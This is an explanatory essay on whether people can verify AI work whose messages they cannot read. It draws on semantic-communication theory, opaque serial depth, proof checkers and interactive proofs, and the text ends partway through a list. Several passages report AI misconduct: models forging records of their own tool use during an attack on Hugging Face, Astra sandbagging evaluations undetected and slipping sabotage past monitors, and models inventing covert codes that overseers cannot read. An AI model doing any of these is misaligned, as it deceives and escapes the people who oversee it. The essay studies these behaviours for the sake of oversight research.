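# Can a Human Check Safety, Honesty and Long-Term Benefit When an AI's Messages Cannot Be Understood?

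## Goals, proxies and messages a human cannot read

A person can act on an AI's signals without knowing what they mean. Suppose someone hears tones in an earpiece and has learned only that turning left after a high tone and right after a low one usually works out. These tones are an example of opaque communication, meaning messages that influence what a person (or another AI) does, but whose meaning the person cannot read or cannot rely on. If the person is walking towards a landmark in plain view, this hardly matters, because they can see at every step whether they are getting closer. If they follow similar tones to choose a medical treatment, or to decide whether to let software run a power station, they have no comparable way to see whether the tones are helping. For which goals can a person tell that they are making progress?

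### Goals, proxies and checks

A goal is what a person wants to be true, whether or not anyone can measure it. For example, a parent wants a child to understand fractions. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the goal, such as the child's mark on Friday's test. A progress measure is a proxy that the person can read during the task and that shows whether the goal is getting closer, such as the remaining distance on a car's satnav. Friday's mark is a poor progress measure because it arrives when the week's teaching is over.

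A shop's banknote detector can illustrate three terms used to describe checks. Its specification is the exact statement of what it tests, such as an infrared pattern and magnetic ink. Soundness is a limit on how often a check accepts something false or bad (for example, at most one forgery in a thousand). Completeness is a guarantee of how often it accepts something true or good (for example, at least 99 genuine notes in 100). A shop needs both, because a detector could be perfectly sound by rejecting every note or perfectly complete by accepting every note. Even a detector that does very well on both will accept a genuine note that the customer stole, because its specification doesn't cover theft. Much of the difficulty in checking AI is similar, in that the check works but tests something slightly different from what people wanted.

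The word "alignment", the usual name for the goal in AI safety, has several competing meanings. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) urge researchers to distinguish alignment as a high-level ideal from the "alignment proxies" that experiments measure. They also find at least three such ideals. The first is that an AI reliably does the tasks people give it, the second is that its use doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends, and the third is that it doesn't pursue undesirable effects in the world, with AI takeover as the extreme case. These ideals can conflict. A model that makes fewer confident false statements is more reliable, but someone worried about takeover may object that the same change makes a possibly hostile system more competent. A rise in an "alignment score" therefore means little unless researchers specify which goal the score is a proxy for.

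Checks can also be divided into outcome checks, which examine the result an AI produced, and process checks, which examine how the AI produced it, including its reasoning and internal states. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes nearly the same distinction between output-focused and process-focused verification, where verifying something means reaching justified confidence in it. For example, measuring how much sunlight a new solar cell converts to electricity is output-focused, while reasoning that the manufacturer has made many good cells before and vouches for this one is process-focused. Carlsmith counts an independent auditor's verdict as output-focused, but not if the manufacturer funds and staffs the auditor, because the auditor's reliability then depends on the manufacturer's.

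Pure outcome checks are rare. Carlsmith's best candidate is factoring, because no matter who offers two factors of a large number, a person can multiply them and see whether the product matches, though this doesn't show that the factors are prime. The solar cell test is weaker than it looks, because a sufficiently capable adversary might build a cell that passes every test on the engineer's list and still doesn't work as intended. An engineer who trusts the tests is therefore also relying on the fact that an ordinary company made the cell. Carlsmith locates a good part of the alignment problem here. As AI systems become better at deceiving people or tampering with measurements, people's own checks carry less weight, and they have to rely on what they know about the process or on an evaluator whose errors are independent of that process. For an unrecoverable catastrophe, or for any forecast,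 people can't check the outcome before they have to decide. Process checks are therefore especially important for safety and long-term benefit, but they are also the checks that opacity threatens most directly.

### Four kinds of opacity

People use "opaque" for at least four different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The clearest example of a message that humans cannot read is a vector, which is a list of numbers. Everything inside a language model takes this form. Most models frequently turn the numbers into words, but some research systems skip this step. Meta's COCONUT, for example, feeds its internal state directly back in as its next input. Tools that turn internal states into text address this kind of opacity.

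AIs can also develop codes between themselves, made of symbols a person can see and even pronounce but not interpret. A model can also write readable text that misrepresents its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects documented ways this can happen, including explanations that a model makes up after the fact, messages hidden inside innocent-looking text (steganography), and text that training has pushed a model to sanitise. Translation doesn't help here because the text is already in English, so a person needs some way to compare it with the model's computation.

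Finally, a text may be readable and accurate but concern matters too complex for its reader to judge, as when a patient reads a surgeon's notes. Carlsmith describes this problem when he writes of AI working in domains and at speeds that people can't realistically follow. The problem weakens outcome checks as well as process checks, since someone who can't judge the argument for a new reactor design often can't judge the design either.

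Codes between AIs are the easiest of the four to study in a laboratory. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) used a referential game to study models that take in both images and text. A sender and a receiver see the same ten images in different orders, the sender describes one, and the receiver must identify it. In some games the sender used ordinary language. In others, the prompt told it to invent either a concise language for the images or a covert one that the receiver could understand but an uninformed overseer could not. The concise languages included words such as *snarp*, which OpenAI's GPT-4o defined as "a combination of a zorp and a plok in close proximity".

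With GPT-4o as both sender and receiver and flags as the images, the covert code succeeded 98% of the time when the sender shared its dictionary. When the receiver had to devise its own dictionary from the same images, the code succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 53% for a GPT-4o overseer that read the messages as ordinary language. Other models did much worse as receivers without the dictionary (43% for Qwen, 22% for Pixtral). Two copies of the same model are apparently similar enough for one to partly decode the other's messages without a shared dictionary.

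Fifteen people then played the receiver, also without a dictionary:

| Receiver (GPT-4o sending) | Ordinary language | Concise code | Covert code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% | 53% |
| Average of four models | 80% | 47% | 33% |
| People | 85% | 43% | 31% |

GPT-4o beat the human players in every condition, but the four models together were about level with them. GPT-4o's advantage seems to come from reading messages written by the same model, or from being the best player, and the experiment doesn't show that machines in general understand each other better than people understand them. People scored above the 10% expected from guessing even on the covert code, so they understood some of it. The models were also told to invent these languages. The effect was smaller without that instruction. When the researchers limited GPT-4o to a single word of ordinary language, it invented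 46% of its words for flags, and Qwen invented none.

Scoring this game required only checking whether the receiver picked the right image, not understanding the messages. The score does not show what else a message might carry.

### How much a model can compute without writing anything

For vectors, researchers can quantify the opacity. Nearly all frontier AI systems use a design called the transformer, which passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers to produce one token (a word or a piece of one), then takes that token back in before computing the next. A reasoning model writes a long series of these tokens, its chain of thought, before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one can't run longer than a single pass through the layers unless it goes through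 the written text, where a monitor can read it.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made the argument exact. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step. To measure length, they picture the network as a circuit of simple gates with at most two inputs each. The depth of a network that computes the function $f$ is then

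$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits of reasonable size that compute $f$, and $P$ over the paths from an input to an output. Only steps that must wait for one another add to the depth. Summing 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but only ten levels of gates, because the gates can add pairs in parallel, then pairs of those sums, and so on. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds.

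The size of the figure depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, settle this by looking at where the tokens came from. A step counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable output there, if its developers haven't added new symbols to the vocabulary, and if they haven't altered the model to treat the tokens as some other type of data. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, internal width $d$ and text length $S$, the depth is then roughly

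$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

Google's small Gemma 3 1B model has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens. These figures give 1,976. Sheffield and colleagues counted layer by layer and got 1,954.

No open-weight model that reasons in a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly. If training compute keeps rising fivefold a year and depth keeps its present relation to model size, depth will grow about 1.22-fold a year, doubling every three to four years. A change of design could suddenly increase it far more. A model that takes 1,000 reasoning steps in vectors, with no words in between, has 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. Even Gemma 3 1B, rebuilt that way, would reach nearly two million,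 more than a hundred times the current open-weight maximum.

Opaque serial depth is itself an imperfect proxy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scores high mainly because each of its 61 layers runs two long but trivial normalisation routines, which add 12,200 to the count but couldn't hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. A more important limitation is that they deliberately count text as readable even if it becomes garbled or misleading during ordinary training, because they wanted a number that developers can calculate before training starts. A low depth is therefore evidence that long reasoning has to pass through words, but not that the words are true.

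### The dispute over Astra

That difference was easy to overlook in September 2026, when The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had built its new model Astra partly as a looped transformer. Such a model sends its numbers through the same block of layers several times before it writes each token. It still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between written tokens. Kahn (2026) reported sharp criticism in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed out that when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the only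 ways to work out what had happened. Several of the critics Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow the precedent and extend it until nothing legible remained.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from the same week, finds that answer mostly reassuring. It argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model looped once. The machine-learning writer Raschka likewise calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak" that need not obscure any reasoning. But the post also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, who noted that Pachocki's statement is consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now and could easily turn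 up. Making an ordinary transformer deeper requires training a deeper model.

Hidden reasoning probably becomes dangerous with a smaller increase in model depth than people once assumed. The models in the Hugging Face incident forged records of their own tool use. A model that can do this needs only enough hidden reasoning to plan the forgery, and can then do more of its thinking unmonitored. The post's guess is that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a robust scheme, but that ten or twenty times might be enough. If this is right, the danger begins well short of the thousandfold increase that a switch to reasoning in vectors would bring. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models, which would be several years of ordinary growth in one step. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the looped design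 as of mid-October.

OpenAI's own tests give stronger grounds for concern than Astra's architecture does, and they mostly concern what the model leaves out of its text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on September 3, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which people told the model to hide, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. According to Axios'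 *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI also says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that this was not intentional.

The cause of the decline is unclear. Greater depth may have contributed, but Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. One reason, according to Tech Brew, is that models are getting better at manipulating how they put their thoughts into words. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic had raised comparable concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. No developer has confirmed having a frontier model that reasons only in vectors. The leading models of late 2026 still do their long reasoning largely in words, but those words are becoming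 a less reliable guide to the reasoning.

There are four main positions on what a person who depends on such systems can check. The most relaxed is that checkable progress towards the goal is enough, even if the person doesn't understand the messages. Another is that when a claim is too hard to check as a whole, questioning by a person or a rival AI can break it into pieces that a person can check. A third is to translate the messages and the internal states behind them into words, and check those. The sceptical position is that reaching a visible target is an exceptional case, and that success at it makes the prospects for safety, honesty and long-term benefit look better than they are.

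## The case that checkable progress is enough without understanding

The most relaxed of the four positions is that a good measure of progress can substitute for understanding an AI's messages. Someone can hold this position without claiming that the messages are harmless, or even true. They have a reason to carry on while they keep getting closer to the goal, and a reason to change how they read the messages if progress stops. This claim is easiest to assess in a task small enough to work through completely.

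### Following symbols across a grid

Suppose a person is on a large grid and their target is 3 squares east and 4 squares north. A display always shows the number of moves left, which starts at 7. Before each move, an AI that can see the whole grid sends one of four symbols (P, Q, R or S). The person knows that each symbol stands for a direction but not which one, so there are 4! = 24 possible codebooks. The AI always sends the symbol for a direction that brings the person closer to the target, and it deals with east and west before north and south. The person picks a codebook, follows it, and drops it the first time a move doesn't lower the number on the display.

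Suppose the symbols mean east, north, west and south, in that order, but the person starts with the first two swapped. The AI sends P, for east. The person goes north, and the distance still falls to 6 because the target is also to the north. Three more moves like this bring it down to 3. The fifth move takes the person one square too far north, so the distance rises to 4 and they drop the codebook. If they happen to pick the right codebook next, they go east three times, and the AI then sends S to bring them back south. They arrive after nine moves in total.

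The person kept the wrong codebook for four moves because following it happened to help. They also never saw Q or R, so they arrived with no evidence about which means north and which means west.

The guarantee still holds. Every move changes the distance by exactly one, so a trip with $w$ wrong moves takes $7 + 2w$ moves. The right codebook never fails, so the person makes at most 23 wrong moves and arrives within 53. They also have some protection against a dishonest AI. After 24 wrong moves, every codebook has failed, so they know the AI isn't using any fixed code to help them. Such an AI can waste their time, but it can't make them believe they have arrived when they haven't.

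Trying codebooks one at a time stops working when the code gets bigger. If 16 symbols stand for 16 different moves (one to four squares in each direction, say), there are 16! codebooks, or about 2.1 × 10^13. Testing one per second would take about 660,000 years. The person has to learn symbol by symbol instead. When obeying a symbol fails to reduce the distance, they rule out that meaning for that symbol, and the first such failure eliminates a sixteenth of all the codebooks. There are only 16 × 15 = 240 wrong pairings of symbol and move, so the person makes at most 240 mistakes.

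Robots can learn in much the same way. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2019), in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions*, built a robot that treats a teacher's gesture as an instruction but has to learn which action it refers to. Each situation in which the teacher repeats a gesture adds evidence about its meaning. Their assumptions are close to those of the grid. The robot can observe its situation, detect a fixed set of signals, and use an evaluation function that would let it find the best action in every situation. Given that function, the robot could eventually learn the task without instructions. The gestures only speed up learning, as they did in simulated sorting and maze tasks and on a real robot.

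The grid task is odd in the same way. A person who ignored the AI, tried each direction in turn and undid any move that didn't help would arrive within 13 moves. Opaque advice is much more useful when a person can recognise a good answer but couldn't have found it, and computer scientists have worked out how much it can help in that case.

### Getting answers from a stranger

Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, used a computational problem to ask whether two parties with no common language can communicate meaningfully. In their setup, Bob, a computer with limited time, has to answer yes-or-no questions of some hard kind, such as whether his machine has a virus. Alice is far more powerful, but Bob doesn't know how to read her messages.

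The result depends on two definitions. Alice is *helpful* for a problem if some efficient Bob can get the right answer from her with probability at least 2/3, whatever messages anyone has exchanged with her before. Without the condition about earlier messages, the definition could include an Alice who swaps yes and no based on secret coin tosses. She would be giving the answers in a sense, but no outsider could use them.

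A Bob is *universal* for a problem if he meets two requirements. The first, completeness, is that he gets the right answers from every helpful Alice in an expected time that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, though the polynomial may differ from one Alice to another. The second, soundness, is that no Alice, helpful or not, can lead him to a wrong answer more than a third of the time.

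Juba and Sudan proved that a universal Bob exists for every PSPACE-complete problem. These are the hardest of the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Bob tries one interpretation of Alice's messages after another. Under each, he makes her prove her answer through a series of questions, in a way that a weak computer can check, and if the proof fails he moves on to the next.

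The converse is arguably more informative. It applies to any problem outside PSPACE and any class of helpful Alices that is *semantically closed*, meaning that whenever the class contains an Alice, it also contains every version of her who speaks through an efficient, reversible dictionary. For every efficient Bob, such a class contains an Alice who misleads him, even though she is helpful to somebody.

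PSPACE is also exactly the limit for a Bob who understands Alice perfectly but doesn't trust her. In this setting, not understanding her limits Bob as much as not trusting her, because either way he can only use the answers he can check. This result strongly supports the relaxed position for problems inside PSPACE and counts strongly against it for problems outside.

Checking also doesn't always recover the meaning. Juba and Sudan describe two speakers whose dictionaries swap left with right, clockwise with counter-clockwise, and so on. The conversation makes sense to both, and neither can discover the swap unless something reveals it. Juba and Sudan conclude that a theory of this kind has to count an interaction as a success if nobody can tell it apart from one. That is acceptable for someone who wants a virus found, but probably not for someone who wants to know what Alice actually thinks.

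### Sensing

*Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) proposes more generally that communication without a common language is feasible if the parties' goals are verifiable and compatible. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) develops this into a theory that covers goals of any kind, with a user, a server that might help the user, and a referee that watches the environment and decides whether the user is achieving the goal. In one example, the user is a computer that must print a page without being told which format the printer uses. It can try every format and check what comes out. The printer is useful because it can put ink on paper, even if it is no cleverer than the computer.

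The user usually can't see the referee's verdict, but it may have sensing, its own feedback on whether its current way of reading the messages is working. Juba and Vempala define sensing exactly in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*. Let $V$ be a yes-or-no function of what the user sees, and let an error be a round that the referee counts as a failure. The bound $B$ and the failure probability $\varepsilon$ may depend on the size of the problem.

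- $V$ is $(B, \varepsilon)$-safe if, after any error, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, either $V$ gives a "no" within $B$ rounds or no more than $B$ errors ever occur.
- $V$ is $(B, \varepsilon)$-viable with a server if some user strategy exists for which, from any starting point and with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, $V$ gives a "yes" in every round after the first $B$.

Safety in this sense is a form of soundness, unrelated to AI safety, and viability is a form of completeness. On the grid, checking whether the distance fell is safe and viable with $B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, which is close to the best possible for sensing.

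The main theorem of Goldreich and colleagues, as Juba and Vempala restate it, concerns goals that consist of an endless series of sessions of fixed length, where success means making only finitely many errors. It has these assumptions:

- The user can list all the candidate strategies.
- A single sensing function is safe for every strategy on the list, with a bound $B$ that the user can compute.
- For every server in the class, at least one strategy on the list makes the sensing viable.
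- Either viability holds with $\varepsilon = 0$, or the bounds grow slowly enough along the list ($B_{i+1} < B_i / 2\varepsilon$).

Under these assumptions, one universal strategy achieves the goal with every server in the class and makes at most on the order of $B^2$ errors, times a constant that depends on the server. Roughly, a user who can sense progress can get help from any server that would help some user.

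The theorem allows any finite number of early errors, so it suits tasks like printing better than tasks like surgery, where one error can do lasting harm. For goals with a single attempt, Goldreich and colleagues proved that sensing is both necessary and sufficient, and that no strategy works with every helpful server without it. For endless goals, they found that sensing isn't strictly necessary, but they still recommend that designers give users a way to sense progress. Juba draws the same lesson in *Compatibility among Diversity* for devices that have to work with many independently designed partners.

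### The cost of trying everything

The universal strategy works its way down a list, as the person on the grid does. If the right strategy is number $i$ on the list, Juba and Vempala bound the errors by

$$3i \cdot \max\{s, v\}^2$$

where $s$ and $v$ are the bounds for safety and viability. With four symbols $i$ is at most 24, but with sixteen it can exceed 20 trillion. In general, $i$ can grow exponentially with the length of the right strategy's description.

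Some of this computing time is unavoidable. Juba and Sudan showed that their Bob needs exponential time unless randomised computers can solve every PSPACE problem efficiently, which almost no complexity theorist believes. Passwords are a more familiar reason for the delay. A server that does nothing until it receives a password can still count as helpful, because someone knows the password, but a stranger has to guess it. Goldreich and colleagues offer their solutions as proofs that the task is possible, and don't recommend building them.

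A user can avoid this problem by learning symbol by symbol, and Juba and Vempala showed exactly when that works. They considered goals in which every round is a separate session and sensing is safe and viable within one round. For these goals, a universal user is equivalent to an online learner, an algorithm that repeatedly receives an input, makes a prediction and finds out whether it was right. A learner that makes at most $m$ mistakes can be turned into a universal user that makes at most $m + 1$ errors, and a universal user that makes at most $m$ errors can be turned into a learner that makes at most $m$ mistakes.

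The proof relies on "no" feedback, which shows that the user did something the right strategy wouldn't have done. A "yes" may be luck, as it was for the swapped codebook's first four moves, so the learner must be "conservative" and switch strategies only after a "no".

Because of this equivalence, known results about learning carry over, and some are encouraging. A linear threshold strategy multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and acts if the total passes a threshold. With ten inputs and 8-bit weights there are roughly 10^33 possible settings, but the number of mistakes grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and the length of the weights.

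Other results are discouraging. Suppose the right response is some unknown linear transformation of a 20-bit message. If the only feedback is "right" or "wrong", any learner can be forced into more than 524,000 mistakes. If each "wrong" also comes with the position of one incorrect bit, a learner can succeed with at most 400. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, most natural classes of strategies have no efficient universal user of this kind, even when the responses are only yes or no. A progress measure that only reports failure may therefore carry so little information that a person could never learn the code in practice, even though the theory guarantees success in the end.

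Shared expectations also help. If a server's designers had a typical user in mind and the actual user is fairly typical, a good strategy will come near the top of the list. Juba and Vempala proved that a user needs some shared expectation of this kind to work efficiently with a whole class of servers. Without one, if the servers look alike until the user succeeds, the user can do little better than pick strategies at random from the most favourable distribution. An AI that communicates in ways unlike anything people expect would therefore be hard to work with efficiently, even if it were perfectly helpful.

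### Experiments with unfamiliar codes

*Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) reports the published experiment closest to the grid task. In its game, a parent searches a 9 × 9 grid for a lost child. AI agents that trained with one another developed a code of nine tokens, each of which came to stand for a patch of the grid. People then played with an AI partner. In 20 trials they were the child and chose one token to tell the AI parent where they were. In another 20 they were the parent, saw one token, and had to walk to the child. A trial ended when the parent found the child or had taken 20 steps. The researchers recruited 106 people online and removed 30 who hadn't finished or had failed an attention check.

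Half of the participants used the learned tokens, in which similar tokens refer to nearby places. The other half used a baseline code without that structure. Teams needed an average of 12.74 steps per trial with the learned tokens and 13.64 with the baseline, a small but statistically significant difference. It came mainly from trials in which the person was the child and sent the token (13.09 steps against 14.54). When the person was the parent and had to follow a token of unknown meaning, the choice of code made no significant difference. Karten and colleagues suggest that human parents, unlike the AI ones, keep exploring when a message doesn't work. People chose faster over the trials, but the researchers didn't directly observe any improvement in the teams' results.

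This is weak evidence about following opaque messages. No group searched without tokens, so we can't tell how much the tokens helped. The layout of the tokens on the screen could also hint at their meanings. Karten and colleagues describe no display of the remaining distance, so the parents' sensing was much poorer than on the grid.

Experiments between artificial agents have had clearer success. Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020), in *Learning to cooperate*, trained agents that solved navigation tasks in various gridworlds efficiently, and in many cases optimally. Their signals stood for things like "up" or "upper left room". In *Mastering emergent language* (2019), one agent guided another with a code that emerged in training, and the researchers could then use the code themselves to steer the follower along paths they had chosen. Both codes were opaque only at first, but tasks this simple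 may not require messages that people would find hard to interpret.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan, in *First Contact*, turned the problem round in 2022. Their machine had to work out what a person's signals meant, without knowing the person's task and without any explicit feedback. Twelve human participants tried to move a cursor to a target with a mouse whose movements the interface rotated by some angle. After every ten attempts, the software scored the current angle and chose another. The score was the mutual information between the person's command $x_t$ and the resulting change of state from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$:

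$$I(x_t, (s_t, s_{t+1})) = H(x_t) - H(x_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The score is high when the person gives varied commands overall but each command is easy to infer from the change on the screen. Reddy and colleagues expected people to give less noisy commands when an interface feels intuitive. In under 30 minutes, the software found settings that let participants reach the target faster than random angles did. It usually settled on either no rotation or a half turn, which people find easy to reverse in their heads.

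The participants could see the cursor and the target throughout, so they could judge progress very well, while the software had only a proxy score. The proxy failed badly on data from an earlier study, in which an assistant helped people play the video game Lunar Lander by ignoring many of their commands to prevent crashes. Players did better, but the score fell because their commands had less effect on the next moment. The score correlated positively with performance only when Reddy and colleagues measured the commands' effect on the end of the episode instead. Choosing the right interval requires knowing how far ahead the person is aiming, which Reddy and colleagues call the main limit on the method's generality. The largest interface they trained had only eight parameters, and its only user was the first author, who occasionally landed the spacecraft with hand gestures.

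A machine can sometimes recover meaning from much messier signals. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) used recordings of brain activity from 29 people to work out which face each had in mind, without labels or a decoder trained in advance. In a validation study with 53 people, the generated faces were indistinguishable from the intended ones. This supports the view that unlabelled signals can carry recoverable meaning, but again a machine recovered it.

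*Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025), a collaborative navigation study, has the most impressive headline figure. When both partners adapted to each other, they reached the goal on an 8 × 8 grid 85.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted. But no people took part, which Li and Song acknowledge as a limitation. The "human" was a neural network programmed to make some human-like mistakes, such as garbling 5% of its messages. The roles were also the reverse of the case considered here, since the simulated human saw the whole map and sent hints while the AI moved through the grid. The baseline lacked several components at once, so it's unclear which accounts for the gap. The paper also tests variants of the system, and the best of these succeeded only 15.6% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the headline result.

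None of these experiments gives a person both a reliable distance reading and an unknown code to follow. The theory makes it likely that people would manage with a small code, but how large a code they could handle still has to be tested.

### Proofs accepted before anyone understands them

The best real example for the relaxed position comes from mathematics. Someone writes a theorem as an exact formal statement in a proof checker such as Lean, and the AI supplies a proof in the same language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. It can do this even when the proof is far too long and strange for anyone to follow. The kernel won't accept a proof of a false theorem unless it has a bug or the axioms contradict each other.

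In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the proof was in Lean a day after the models found it. Mathematicians normally need far longer to absorb a major proof, but they could know this one was correct without absorbing it. As with Bob and Alice, the answer was very hard to find and fairly easy to check. Unlike the grid, a proof checker doesn't show how close an unfinished proof is to being complete, so a person can't use it to steer the search.

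*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) calls this asymmetry "Check-but-never-Know". Its main example is Move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first dismissed the move as a mistake, but it proved decisive. Anyone can check who won a game of Go, but the paper argues that people may be unable to understand such a strategy if no chain of human-sized steps leads to it. The example doesn't quite support "never", since experts did come to recognise what the move had achieved, which suggests that people can check a result first and perhaps understand it later.

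The checker's guarantee covers only the formal statement, so that statement has to match what people meant. Ordinary mistakes can make the two differ. A theorem about "every even prime greater than 2" will pass whatever it concludes, because there are no such numbers. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement written without accounting for this may not describe ordinary arithmetic.

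Even a carefully written statement can address a slightly different question from the one a reader wants answered. As Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in September that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Even a flawless check of that proof could not settle the case with no outside force. A proof of that case came only in November, from Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, as the mathematician Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity…* (2026). A person therefore still has to understand the statement and the definitions it relies on. In mathematics this is usually much less work than understanding the proof, because the statement tends to be far shorter and specialists have often argued over its wording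 for decades.

People disagree about whether accepting a result without understanding it counts as progress. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) treats a verified result as only *potential* progress until people can explain it, criticise it and build on it. If AI produces verified results faster than people can absorb them, the share that anyone understands will fall. The paper proposes that reports of AI-found results state whether any human can explain why the results hold. It accepts that researchers may sometimes skip understanding, for example when a faster result would save many lives, but says they should make that decision openly.

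*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility that some discoveries will rest on new kinds of mathematics that AIs can communicate to each other but not explain to people, in which case insisting on human understanding might only slow progress. The paper still favours explanation, because people need it to give feedback and to direct research towards discoveries that AI can't yet make. It also notes that people might struggle to recognise an unintelligible discovery as significant. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, but not whether it matters or what to try next.

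Outside mathematics, there is often no formal statement for a proof checker to check. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) says institutions are already starting to delegate judgement to systems whose reasoning they can't fully examine, in areas such as military logistics, financial risk and critical infrastructure. It argues that although a system may be right often enough to become indispensable, "the model said so" can't be the end of the discussion when a decision has serious consequences. It values mathematics as the language for stating exactly what follows from what and which assumptions an argument needs. Few recommendations about supply lines or power stations come with a statement of that kind, and someone has to write one before a proof checker can be used.

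## The case that questioning can make hard claims checkable

A person judging an AI's argument often can't check every line as a proof checker would, because the argument is too long or technical, or because nobody has put it into a form that a machine could check. Supporters of questioning argue that the person can instead ask the AI, or a rival AI, about a few pieces of the argument and accept the claim only if the answers hold up.

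### Questions the prover cannot prepare for

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She can test this without seeing the colours herself. She tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls behind her back, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the friend sees two colours, he will always know. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and has one chance in 1,024 of being right ten times in a row.

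This is an interactive proof, a kind of test that Shafi Goldwasser and other computer scientists developed in the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier asks questions before deciding whether to accept it. The test works because the prover has to commit to the claim before learning the questions. The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover finds the answers.

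A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 does something similar for arithmetic. Suppose an AI says that multiplying two grids of numbers (matrices) $A$ and $B$ gives a third, $C$. If each grid has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, multiplying them directly takes about 2 billion additions and multiplications. Freivalds' test instead picks a random column of zeros and ones, $t$, and compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$, which takes about 6 million. For example, take

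$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. Of the four possible choices of $t$, the columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) reveal the error, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) don't. With (0, 1), for example, $A(Bt)$ is (22, 50) but $Ct$ is (22, 51).

A wrong product passes the check for at most half of the possible columns $t$. If $C$ is wrong, then $D = AB - C$ has a non-zero entry in some row $j$ and column $k$. Switching the $k$th number in $t$ from 0 to 1 changes the $j$th entry of $Dt$ by the value of that non-zero entry, so the $j$th entry of $Dt$ can't be zero both times, and at least one column in each such pair exposes the error. An AI that knew $t$ in advance could write a wrong $C$ that passes, so the person has to choose $t$ after the AI has committed to $C$.

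### A protocol for a verifier who makes mistakes

The classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replaced it with a person who sometimes slips. Their main example is an organiser who has to decide whether an AI's conference schedule is free of conflicts. The review goes as follows:

1. The organiser fixes the claim, the records it refers to and a maximum number of rounds.
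2. The AI gives its answer and a general argument for it.
3. The organiser asks for a detail, such as whether a speaker called Lee can attend two particular sessions.
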